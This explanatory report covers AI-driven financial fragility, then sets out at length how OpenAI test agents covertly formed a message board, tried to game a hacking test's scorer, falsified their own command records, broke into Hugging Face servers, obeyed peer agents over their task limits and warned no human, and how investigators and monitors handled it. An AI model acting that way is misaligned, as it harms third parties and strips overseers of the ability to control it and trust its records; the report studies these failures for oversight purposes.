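Fast traders could make the market fragile without sharing a model. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, who buy and sell within seconds, followed the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days. Together with other short-term traders, they never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb one seller's 75,000. A strategy that worked on an ordinary day was therefore inadequate for a sale that large.

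At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still submit, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, and the price stabilised and soon began to recover. This kind of circuit breaker gives buyers time to return before more automatic orders go through.

The pause did not protect every market. Many small investors had no common adviser but had given their brokers the same kind of instruction, a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell if a share falls to a set price. These orders kept reaching markets with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

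The flash crash supports Kohli's distinction, since a synchronised reaction did great damage without any shared AI judgement. But it does not confirm the size of the simulated losses. The crash started with one very large sale and was mostly over in 36 minutes, and Kohli's simulation cannot reproduce a crash that short because it advances a day at a time.

### What financial authorities know so far

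In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that using the same models or data could lead firms to take similar positions and then sell at the same time under stress. It also warned that a weakness in a widely used model could cause many banks to misjudge the same risks, and that an outage at a major provider could interrupt payments.

The committee also gave reasons for doubt. AI could help firms manage risk and avoid forced sales, and investment managers could use it to offer clients more varied portfolios. Specialist trading firms tended to develop their models in-house. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

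The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members early in 2025 and found that few collected data on whether AI makes trading more alike. The board concluded in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that there was still little empirical evidence that such similarity affected markets. But it cited a study that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings, which suggests that some investors already relied on the same product.

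The board had no direct measure of the danger, so it proposed indirect ones, including the number of institutions that use each popular model. Kohli's results suggest that this count would help authorities judge the damage a compromised provider could do, but not predict a market-wide sale. In 240 simulated markets with varied settings, the concentration of providers did not help forecast the falls that agents caused. An index based on the agents' combined trades, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in those falls. Authorities could not rely on ordinary volatility figures either, because most of the agents' effect came in a few bad weeks. Even when agents managed 15% of the market, they raised its annual volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%.

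To calculate such an index for a real market, authorities would need to know the combined trades of agents at many competing firms. Kohli proposes that each firm submit an encrypted total, so that a regulator could see the sum without seeing any client's trades. The Financial Stability Board also suggested tracking how freely AI models can trade without human approval. This could help identify agents that might sell before anyone intervenes, but authorities would also need to know how similar the agents' selling rules are.

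In April 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee published the Bank of England's response to the committee's recommendation for AI-specific stress tests. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, the bank was analysing scenarios for how AI could affect the economy and core financial markets. To cover both faults that Kohli separates, such an exercise would need one scenario in which a popular model gives bad advice and another in which the advice is sound but too many clients have the same rule for when to sell.

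## The OpenAI agents that formed a group and attacked Hugging Face

Kohli's simulated investment agents affected one another only through prices, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in separate compartments found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI had not intended this. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages this way, and about 700 took part in breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model.

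*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them access to its records over six days and could remove confidential details from their report. They used other AI models to read most of the material, so some details may be wrong. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also covers what happened before and after the attack. It came out on the same day, with a longer technical report.

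### How isolated agents found one another

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. From 7 July, it started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). Some were allotted enough computation to run for days.

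The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the program could not be broken through the specified weakness. They did not intend this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. According to OpenAI, these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

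The sandboxes shared one resource, a store called Artifactory from which agents could install software. The store did not hide one user's activity from another, so an agent that searched it could see traces of the others. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folders' names. It had concluded that its task was impossible, so it created a folder and used the name to ask for ideas.

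Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues found that other agents had set up a smaller message board in another part of the store about five hours before PHASEONE10841 did. The group's formation therefore did not depend on one unusually inventive agent.

### Duplicates, coordinators and rules

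About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget. It called itself an "exact duplicate" and asked for notes. PHASEONE10841 sent an encoded file of its findings so the new agent could continue the work after PHASEONE10841's budget ran out. Other agents with matching tasks also formed teams.

The newcomer, which also took the name PHASEONE, became an important coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. But other agents issued most of the assignments, and different coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face, so stopping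 this one agent would probably not have stopped the group.

The agents also developed rules for sharing work. An agent could declare itself the owner of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when no one vetoed this. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

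The rules often failed. One agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages so that readers could check who had written them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

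The agents shared an aim and much of their knowledge, so they came close to being a unified collective. But they did not reliably act as one, and an outsider could not have negotiated with the group or stopped it by persuading a single leader.

### A break-in prompted by a mistaken belief

Within hours of the first message, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the program. OpenAI's scoring system would have accepted the flag, because it did not check how an agent had obtained it. But the agents had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also inspect the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness.

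The group spent the next few days trying to get around it. Agents tried to replace the impossible programs with easier ones, alter the records of their own actions and interfere with the scoring. They relied on the same paper and repeated its description to one another, so having more agents did not add independent checks on the mistaken belief. The usual way to test the belief was to submit an answer, which ended an agent's run before it could tell the others what had happened.

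Some agents therefore left behind programs to report on the scorer after they had submitted. Others tried experiments that could crash their own sandboxes. Recruiters looked for volunteers that had little budget left or that expected to fail because their records already showed the flag. One reluctant agent received a message that its experiment would save "hundreds" of others. Another agreed to end its run early even though it had a very large budget left. But the agent that first proposed reporting on the scorer deleted its own program minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

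Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 agents' records. In these cases, an agent appeared to run one command while running another, or made a command appear to return a false result. All the examples were small tests of the method, and the investigators found no agent that had erased earlier entries by 13 July. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs used by its graders or monitors. Both accounts could be true if those logs were separate from the records the investigators received.

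The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold information about the scorer, or even run part of the test. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents used stolen access together with previously unknown software flaws to start running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 13 July, they had reached 41 of these servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and copied four private code repositories.

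The investigators found no sign that the attack gave the agents what they needed to fool the scorer. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process stopped them but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

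### Who joined and who declined

Some accounts confuse the number of attackers with the number of agents that were already on the board when the attack began.

| Group | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Started by OpenAI for the test | Tens of thousands |
| Used the board by the end of 13 July | About 1,200 |
| On the board at least four hours before the attack | 533, of which over 90% joined the attack |
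| Took part in the attack at any time | About 700 |

Between about 480 and 533 of the attackers came from that group. The other 170 to 220 were mostly agents that reached the board later. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) mistakenly gives 533 as the total number of attackers.

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards. Sol's share was slightly larger among all the agents that had used the board. A search for them returned 1,074 records from the internal model (about 90%) and 122 from Sol (about 10%).

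Leech and Fraser also wrote that around 50 agents, or 10%, declined to join. This figure seems to count all the rest of the 533 agents, but some of those may have been busy with something else or have stopped running. Some agents clearly refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Another dismissed the whole project as hacking and stayed out of it.

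More often, agents objected to one action and continued with the rest. One could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to, though it kept the stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. The request was vetoed, apparently by the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, on the ground that the email would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security).

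No agent alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all the records and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and some saw no easy way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board, which informed only the other agents. An agent that refused to take part but did not tell a person did little to stop the hundreds that had joined.

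### Why so many agents behaved alike

The 90% figure covers only agents that had found the board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started, so it makes the agents' behaviour look more uniform than it was across the whole test. Shared weights cannot fully explain that behaviour, because many other copies of the same research model never used the board.

Shared weights seem to have made cooperation easier. Agents often understood very short, cryptic messages at once, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may be because the agents came from the same or similar models and were working on similar tasks. Agents also had the same ideas independently. On 9 July, one created a folder as a personal mailbox, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Mailboxes spread only later, when agents began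 to copy existing ones. Shared weights can explain why agents invented mailboxes more than once, but the copying also depended on the board.

Training is a second likely cause. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at difficult tasks and to work with other agents through an official messaging tool. After the incident, the company searched old training records and found rare cases in which agents without this tool had communicated by other means. Training had sometimes rewarded them for it. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the model had extended what it learned with the official tool to situations where it had no permission to communicate. This would also partly explain why agents helped others with different tasks.

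The test gave the agents shared incentives, since those with impossible tasks all wanted a way to pass. They also all made the same mistake about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators did not check each classification carefully.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
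|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost all of these agents thought the attack might help them pass the test, and far fewer mentioned an order or a wish to help. But an incentive to cheat does not explain why agents gave away discoveries that brought them no benefit, or risked their own tasks for an experiment. Some of the agents that volunteered for the experiment expected to fail their tasks anyway, so they may have risked little.

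Because agents deferred to the board, many of them could end up following one agent's plan. An agent about to run code on Hugging Face's servers wrote that its task did not permit this, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and ran the code, although the sender had no more authority than it did. Leech and Fraser argue that agents gave the board about as much authority as a developer's instructions.

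Agents also responded to one another's success. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one confirmed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server. The proportion then rose quickly to more than 90%. In the laboratory, agents had followed a majority even when it offered them nothing, but here the majority also appeared to have found something useful. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

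Incentives probably best explain why the agents attacked, while training better explains why they turned to one another. To separate these causes, researchers would need to repeat the test with and without the message board, using different models and solvable tasks. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

In preliminary tests by OpenAI, the tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the company used the system prompt and surrounding software from its public products. This suggests that one change to the instructions and software could have prevented many of the agents from behaving as they did, without any change to their shared weights.

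### What OpenAI's staff saw and missed

Agents had been using the software store to communicate since May. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes and started leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had gained access to the internet, and around then an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission.

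A month later, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. On 27 June, staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic made the store unavailable. When staff investigated the next day, they found that an intruder had gained administrator access. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and built a replacement store. The leaders of the response did not realise that agents had been communicating, or why that mattered. They treated the incident as a security breach and resumed the tests on 7 July.

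OpenAI had erased the message board by rebuilding the store, but agents created another the next day because the model, which had learned in training to look for such channels, was unchanged. From 13 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Replacing the model without clearing what its copies had stored would therefore not have been enough either.

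OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved its monitoring.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The alert that finally led staff to the group came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. The next day, OpenAI connected the alert to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier. Leech and Fraser conclude that OpenAI noticed the problem three times but either dismissed it or failed to escalate it. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

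### Civilization, tribe or badly run system

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the events as the rise and fall of "three consecutive secret AI civilizations". The first lasted from May until the outage on 4 July, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third broke into OpenAI's own systems. He compared the two PHASEONE agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. When critics objected to treating software as human, Patel replied that the agents' behaviour makes no sense without words such as "intention" and "collaboration". He argued that the agents would be just as dangerous whatever people called them.

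Patel's account makes the links between the three episodes clear, but it makes each group sound more self-contained than it was. The agents depended on OpenAI for computing power and the store, and most of the second group disappeared within a few hours when their runs stopped. The comparison with ancient rulers also suggests a chain of command that the board did not have.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objected that each agent is only an ordinary program that calls a language model in a loop. He first described the "swarm" as a standard way to divide a long job among such loops. In a correction on 1 September, he acknowledged that OpenAI had started many hundreds of independent loops. His first explanation therefore does not show how agents with separate tasks came to work together, which he called the most unexpected part of the incident.

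Newport also warned against taking the agents' written reasoning at face value. Models sometimes give plausible reasons that have little to do with how they reached an answer, and they may imitate science fiction about rebellious machines. This weakens the evidence about motives, including the table of reasons and the claim that agents sacrificed themselves for others. It affects the evidence of what the agents did less, because the messages, copied files and break-ins are documented. Newport thinks companies should stop running such loops without supervision and be legally liable for the damage the loops cause.

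Haldar argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that the incident was mainly an engineering failure. He says an agent should never be able to edit the record of its own actions, because investigators can then no longer trust that record. He adds that ordinary monitoring of the sandboxes' network traffic should have raised an alarm. The repeated warnings support this view, and so does how easily isolated agents reached a shared service.

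Better engineering might have contained the agents, but that would not explain why so many tried to get out. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said that relying only on secure test environments was a "losing battle" because agents would be much more capable in six months. If they still had the same motivation, they would keep looking for gaps.

Michael Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, rejected the word "swarm" for another reason. Members of a swarm, such as birds in a flock, react to their neighbours. Human tribes also share norms, make sacrifices for the group and build institutions that outlast their members. Morris saw all of these in the agents' vetoes, risky experiments and signed messages, and warned that this kind of cooperation is more powerful than swarming.

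Morris's comparison highlights that the agents could coordinate better on the fourth day than on the first, which a list of software flaws would leave out. A later wave of agents even adopted the signatures. But his claim that this behaviour emerged spontaneously understates the role of training. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, and language models learn from huge amounts of human writing about teams, rules and sacrifice. The agents may have reproduced familiar human arrangements without the instincts that Morris thinks produced them in people.

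### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs after the alert on 19 July and began disabling the test throughout the company. By 23 July it had shut down almost all work with the family of research models and locked away their weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account in late August.

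Some of the changes aim to keep agents apart. OpenAI removed Artifactory from these research sandboxes and tightened restrictions on internet access. It is adding separate layers of isolation so that a flaw in one shared service should no longer let agents reach everything else. It is also building a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, because staff cannot stop a group quickly if they have to find its members one by one.

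OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the people who noticed the message board had let the run continue, so new rules specify which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a run.

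OpenAI also plans to reward agents in training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. This training addresses both the impossible tasks and the agents' deference to each other. But OpenAI still wants models that persist at hard problems and work well in groups, so an agent has to judge whether a task is impossible or only very difficult, and whether a message from another copy is a legitimate request.

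## How investigators read the agents' records through other AIs

OpenAI's agents left a written record of nearly everything they did, including their reasoning, but it was far too long for anyone to read. Wijk and colleagues therefore had other AI agents read it. These agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigation tested whether people can understand a large group of AI agents after the fact, when most of its messages have been saved in one place.

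### A record too long to read

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits. Their main sources were a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share, but about 63,000 were separate messages. Each transcript recorded one agent's commands, results and written reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words).

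Even if the average transcript had only a million tokens, the whole set would contain about a billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read it all. AI models could in principle process the same text in under four minutes at the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI, which OpenAI provided free.

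The investigators ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, each for one type of behaviour, such as tampering with records or trying to warn people. For each stretch of a transcript, Sol listed the most relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the top-rated passages and a random sample, looked further into some transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check thoroughly. The investigators had little time, for example, to read the results on joint projects and team structures.

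A good summary is also of limited use if it covers the wrong records. OpenAI first provided about 285 selected transcripts. When the investigators picked 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could find the sender of only three in this set. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, and Sol identified the agent behind 99 of them. Without checking the transcripts against the messages, they might have published an accurate account of a minority of the attackers as if it described the whole group.

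### From a raw message to a published claim

The agents wrote to one another in shorthand. Each message on the main board was a folder name, which limited its length. Most messages began with "zz", probably because the agents' usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages at the top. PHASEONE10841's first request for help was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent asked for ideas because no other part of its target program used the faulty part's output, so the fault could not reveal the flag.

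The agents also gave ordinary words special meanings. A "poisoned" agent had already seen its flag by a forbidden route and expected the scorer to fail it for that. The investigators sometimes misread these terms. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, but it was an agent's name. They published another message with a note saying they did not know what two of its phrases meant.

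The story of the agent KAM1196A went through several steps between the board and the published report. The agent had promised to try a risky experiment, then tried to delay. Another agent sent it a message that included the words "firstflagPOISONED so NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds" and "please honor commit". This means roughly that KAM1196A had no score left to lose, that the information would help hundreds of agents, and that it should keep its promise.

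According to Wijk and colleagues, the experiment was for KAM1196A to try to crash its own target program in the hope that an easier one would replace it. The published part of the message doesn't mention crashing a program, so this explanation had to come from the surrounding records, which an AI agent had read and summarised. The summary quoted KAM1196A's reasoning, in which it weighed a gut feeling against wasting its remaining budget, then decided to honour the commitment.

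The investigators added this story after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer look up the transcript. They had the message in two pieces and joined them because the pieces seemed to belong together. The AI's summary also left it unclear whether KAM1196A had gone through with the experiment. The published report therefore says only that KAM1196A "ultimately appears to decide" to do so, and explains the doubts in footnotes.

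OpenAI then limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from agents' reasoning, though the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased other excerpts and marked the parts they were unsure about. Outside readers can therefore see many of the agents' thoughts only in paraphrase, and an AI often chose the passages that were paraphrased.

Later retellings changed the story further. On 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider operation. The section of the investigators' report that the letter cites describes agents that risked failing their tasks to learn about the scorer, and it doesn't describe any decoys. In an AI-assisted essay on the incident, Rao warns that each retelling leaves out detail and makes it easier for the next reader to mistake an interpretation for an observation.

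### Errors, sympathy and possible deception

Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI readers' work may contain errors the researchers did not catch. One AI agent left a lot of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the falsified commands in the agents' records, and a later search designed to find them still missed some, including PHASEONE10841's.

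Small changes in a definition could also change the results a lot. The final search found that at least 20% of the agents had a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%.

The investigators could check some of the AI's work against known facts. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so AI agents helped build a method to estimate it from moments when an agent had looked up the time. The investigators tested the method by hiding one of these known times and estimating it from the others. The typical error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. They had no similar way to check why an agent joined the attack, so the claims about timing deserve more confidence than the claims about motives.

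The second problem is that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change an innocent description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to review the case, it replied that Sol might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since the message board, which consisted only of other agents, had approved the change.

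AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them, and Sol was reading transcripts from its own copies and from OpenAI's internal model. The investigators worry that its summaries made the agents' reasoning and deception look better than they were. They also suspect that Sol exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. If so, accounts of an AI "civilization" may partly reflect Sol's choice of anecdotes.

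The third possibility is that Sol lied. During the incident, its copies had helped other agents do things they knew were unwanted, and reading about this might have made the copies analysing the records more inclined to cover for the group. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any specific lies, but they are not confident they would have detected one.

Using more copies of Sol would not solve this problem, because they could all have the same bias. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Terra to sort messages by subject, but it belongs to the same model family. Repeating the main searches with another developer's model would have been a better check, though it might share some of Sol's errors. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes they found. They relied so heavily on one model to read the agents' records that a fault in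 that model could have distorted almost every part of their account.

### Records that agents had altered

The agents falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts. In an early version of the trick, an agent started a background program that put false text in front of a command's real output whenever the command contained a trigger word. Later versions could replace the command entirely. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but it immediately returned "SPOOFTEST" instead.

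KAM1196A, the agent whose decision the investigators struggled to establish, invented one of the later methods, so it knew how to falsify the record of what it did. The investigators do not report that it did so in this case.

The falsified commands that Wijk and colleagues found were easy to spot, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. The investigators could not rule out better forgeries, which would be harder to find. But they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate quality if agents had progressed that far, and they found none.

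Gaps were more common than forgeries. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' virtual computers sometimes reset and wiped recent entries. The investigators estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services, and the copy of the board did not include those exchanges.

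The agents' written reasoning was probably less affected by tampering than the records of their commands. A search for agents that planned to falsify their reasoning found none. Agents openly discussed how to fool the scorer, apparently not expecting it to read their reasoning. The investigators therefore found the reasoning especially valuable and relied on it to interpret the messages.

### The terms of access

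OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI* lists what METR believes such investigations need, which is more than METR's staff received.

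| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of Sol, but not of the internal model that about 95% of the attackers ran on |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Most of the relevant activity from 7 to 13 July, but only one transcript from before OpenAI erased the earlier board |
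| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers in some depth |
| Automated searches of training data | None, because the role of training was out of scope |

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message*). He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage was already gone and investigators had only days to read thousands of pages of logs. The comparison fits the time limit better than the evidence, because the internal model is only locked away, and a later inquiry might still be able to test it if OpenAI allowed this.

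David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, objected to METR's dependence on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. He told Nolan that dozens of independent people should have as much time and access as they needed. Wijk and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem, writing that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. But they stand by their conclusions and say that anything important OpenAI removed is noted in the report.

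OpenAI first offered the investigators two days of access, after which they could not draw confident conclusions. The company invited them back twice, and they found much of their strongest evidence, including the falsified commands, on the third visit.

The report, which came out before Nolan's article, says a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. This explains why the investigators used AI but does not answer the objection that they had too little time. At the reading speed assumed above, 30 people could read a billion words in a little over a year. They would probably still want AI to find related passages, but they could check far more of its work.

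Soon afterwards, an episode outside the agreed scope came to light. According to Nolan, independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective found that AI agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits, many of which gave advice on cheating and avoiding human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it.

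The wiki was public, so the Nightingale researchers did not need OpenAI's permission to read it. But they had no transcripts, so they had to infer who was responsible from other clues, such as the account names, about half of which referred to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had much better evidence of what individual agents were thinking, but only for the period OpenAI had chosen.

### Whether future records will be readable

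Investigators may have less written reasoning to work with next time. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding of a "substantial decrease" in how well people and software can detect misbehaviour from Astra's written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* points to two changes: Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes.

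OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says Astra could evade the company's monitors, mainly in tests where it was told to. The company had seen no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside text about something else. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A better-behaved model may give investigators less to investigate, but if something goes wrong, they could find it harder to establish why.

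Fortune's *Reports OpenAI’s Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reported that part of OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, which means running the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token. This can save computing power, but it lets the model do more of its reasoning without putting it into words. In his letter, Blumenthal asked what OpenAI had done to find out whether this would affect records of its agents' actions and reasoning. Raschka, who explains the design in detail, questions whether it has anything to do with hidden reasoning.

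Researchers can make the disagreement more precise by counting how many steps in a row a model can compute without writing anything readable. In a simplified example, a model with 100 layers performs 100 steps before it produces a token. If it runs 40 of those layers three times, it performs 180 steps (60 + 120). Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of this kind that developers can calculate before they train a model. The measure ignores some later training choices that affect how clearly a model writes, so a low figure would not guarantee a readable record.

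The trend extends beyond one model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

These changes concern the reasoning inside each agent, and agents like OpenAI's would still send one another text. But the investigators often needed an agent's reasoning to understand its messages. If investigators have only the messages from the next group of agents, they may find more phrases they cannot explain, like the two that Wijk and colleagues could not.

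Agents could also communicate without words. Inside a model, each token corresponds to a long list of numbers, and much of the information in those numbers is lost when the model writes a single word. Researchers have experimented with sending the numbers directly from one model to another. Copies of one model are well suited to this because they don't need the translation that different models do. An investigator who opened such a message would see only numbers. Researchers are developing AI tools that describe these numbers in ordinary language, but investigators would then have another layer of AI summaries to check.

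Requiring agents to communicate in text would help, but text can also be unreadable. OpenAI's agents shared at least 5,855 files on the board as strings of letters and numbers. The investigators could not fully decode 1,366 of them, and 28 of the files they recovered were in a format used for encrypted data.

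## How people directed the thousands of agents that solved the Navier-Stokes problem

OpenAI deliberately put about 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, less than two months after its agents had formed an unintended group and attacked Hugging Face. The 10,000 agents solved the problem in 88 hours. They sent 2.7 million messages, more than eight every second, so nobody could have followed the work as it happened. OpenAI's staff could still direct the group because they could check the finished proof without knowing how the agents had found it.

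The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, by constructing a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up while its total energy stays finite.

### What the staff decided

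News reports took these figures from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which also describes how the company organised the work. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. They set a new internal model, still in training, to work on all the unsolved Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their own group.

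The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. A and B are claims that flows stay smooth, while C and D are claims that a flow can break down, with a smooth outside force allowed to push the fluid. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. It also set easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

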